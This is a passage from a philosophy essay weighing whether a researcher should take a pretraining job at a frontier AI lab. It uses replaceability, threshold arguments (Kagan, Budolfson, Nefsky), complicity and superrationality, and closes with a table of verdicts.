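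The post also notes that people can feel fully responsible for the good they do but only partly responsible for the harm. Ruth would make the same mistake if she applied replaceability only to the harm she does.

### A small chance of a large effect

Ruth doesn't know whether the lab would replace her. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) discusses this kind of uncertainty using the example of a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 causes the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know whether her purchase will trigger an order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. On average, each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, the same as if the butcher ordered them singly.

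Suppose a lab can start another pretraining project only with a full team of 25. If Ruth has a 1 in 25 chance of completing a team, her acceptance adds one researcher's work on average (25 × 1/25). On this view, "I probably won't make a difference" is a poor justification for taking the job.

Mark Budolfson objected in a 2019 paper that a person's chance of triggering the large effect may be far smaller than this. Real suppliers keep spare stock and throw some away, so one purchase may almost never change an order. A lab can have spare candidates too. Suppose 35 people are good enough for the 25 places. Ruth's answer then matters only if exactly ten of the other 34 refuse. If fewer refuse, the lab fills the team without her, and if more refuse, it can't fill the team even if she joins.

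| Chance that each of the others refuses | Chance that Ruth's answer decides | Expected effect, in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| 20% | 6% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 15% | 3.7 |

These figures assume that the candidates decide independently. If refusals are rare, Budolfson is right and Ruth's expected effect is close to nothing, but if they are common, it is larger than one researcher's work. Her expected effect depends on how close the lab is to running out of suitable people, so the evidence on scarcity matters here too. Unless Ruth has inside knowledge of how many other suitable people the lab could hire, she has little reason to depart from the earlier estimate of the average loss.

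Julia Nefsky raised a different problem in her 2012 reply to Kagan. His argument needs some point at which one more contribution makes things noticeably worse, and there may be no such point when harm builds up gradually, as with the stolen beans. Glover's principle would still assign each person a share of the harm, but Nefsky's challenge is to explain why, if no single act makes anyone worse off. But much of what Ruth might affect does have sharp thresholds. A lab either releases a model or doesn't, and one lab reaches a new capability before the others.

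### Taking part in a wrong

A getaway driver can't defend himself by proving that the gang had another driver ready. Most people would say he is guilty because he took part in the robbery, even though it would have happened without him. This is the idea of complicity, and it contradicts premise 3.

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz argues that the airmen were still accountable for what they did together, because each intentionally played a part in it. Forge, who argues that weapons research is wrong and unjustified, agrees with the philosopher Mario Bunge that people who design technologies must accept responsibility for the effects of those technologies.

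Ruth is complicit only if the lab is doing something wrong. Unlike a weapons laboratory, which intends its products to kill, a frontier lab hopes its models will be useful, but it is accused of exposing everyone to a risk they haven't accepted. If Ruth believes this accusation, she has a reason not to help, however easily the lab could replace her. The reason is weaker if she is merely unsure whether the lab is careful enough.

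People can also have good enough reasons to take part in something wrong. Schindler helped supply the German army, and hardly anyone thinks he should have refused. Carlsmith took a similar view of joining a company that might do harm, because he cared most about the effect of his own job there.

Ruth might also owe something to researchers who refuse such jobs. Suppose several of them turn the lab down to slow it, and Ruth, who supports their aim, takes one of the vacancies because she thinks their refusals will probably be enough without hers. Glover thinks this sort of unfairness matters only when it makes things harder for others. When one person stops pushing a car, the rest have to push harder, but nobody has to do more when one person doesn't vote. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) points out that people who care about fairness reject Glover's view because they think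 failing to do one's part is wrong even when it burdens no one.

### If Daniel reasons as Ruth does

Suppose Ruth has doubts about the job but accepts it because she thinks Daniel would take it if she refused. Daniel has the same doubts, and he would accept because he expects someone else to if he refuses. Each can be right about the other, and the lab gets its researcher because all the candidates reason this way.

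Douglas Hofstadter proposed in the 1980s that people in such a situation should take their similarity into account. If they are equally rational and face the same choice, they will reach the same answer, so each should choose the answer that would be best if all of them chose it. He called this superrationality. In the example of the 35 candidates, suppose that 15 others think exactly as Ruth does and the remaining 19 will accept any offer. If Ruth concludes that she should refuse, so do the 15, and the lab has only 19 people for 25 places. If she concludes that she may accept, the team goes ahead. Her refusal would change nothing if the other 15 accepted, but because they all reason as she does, whether the project happens depends on the conclusion they share.

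Many philosophers reject this because they think Ruth should consider only what her choice causes, and it doesn't cause Daniel's, which he may have made last week. Her decision is at most evidence about his, just as a falling barometer is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it.

Even if the principle is sound, it applies only to people who are alike. George's rival has no scruples, so George can't use his own reasoning to predict what the rival will do. Many candidates for frontier labs aren't worried about AI, and others have debts or families that would lead them to decide differently. If only five of the other candidates think as Ruth does, the lab still fills its team.

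The argument from superrationality can sound like the question "what if everyone did that?". Glover thinks that question doesn't help, for a reason he takes from David Lyons. A full description of Ruth's act must include that an equally able person would otherwise take the job, and if everyone in that position did the same, the consequences would be no worse. The argument from superrationality avoids this objection because it relies on a factual claim about how many of the possible replacements will decide as she does.

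### What Ruth should do on each view

The table assumes that Ruth believes the pretraining work does more harm than good. She is fully replaceable if someone else would certainly do exactly the same work, and irreplaceable if nobody else would do it.

| View | If she is fully replaceable | If she is irreplaceable |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Refuse if opposing such work is one of her deepest commitments; otherwise his argument doesn't settle it | Refuse |
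| Glover | Refuse if the side effects of taking the job are worse than those of refusing, as they probably are for her | Refuse |
| MacAskill | Take it if she would use the pay or position to do good, and it violates no deep commitment | Refuse, unless the harm is unintended and the good far greater |
| Kagan and Budolfson | No objection to taking it, since there is no chance of an effect | Refuse |
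| Complicity | Refuse if the lab's project is wrong, unless she could do enough good there to justify taking part | Refuse, with more reason |
| Superrationality | Refuse if enough of her possible replacements reason as she does | Refuse |

Kagan and Budolfson disagree only about cases between these two extremes, which is where Ruth almost certainly is.

Anyone who judges by consequences should give the opposite advice about the safety job: she should take it if nobody else could do the work, and otherwise look for something that wouldn't get done without her. Complicity could still count against taking it, but only if the lab's project is wrong and her work would advance it, for instance by making a dangerous model easier to sell.
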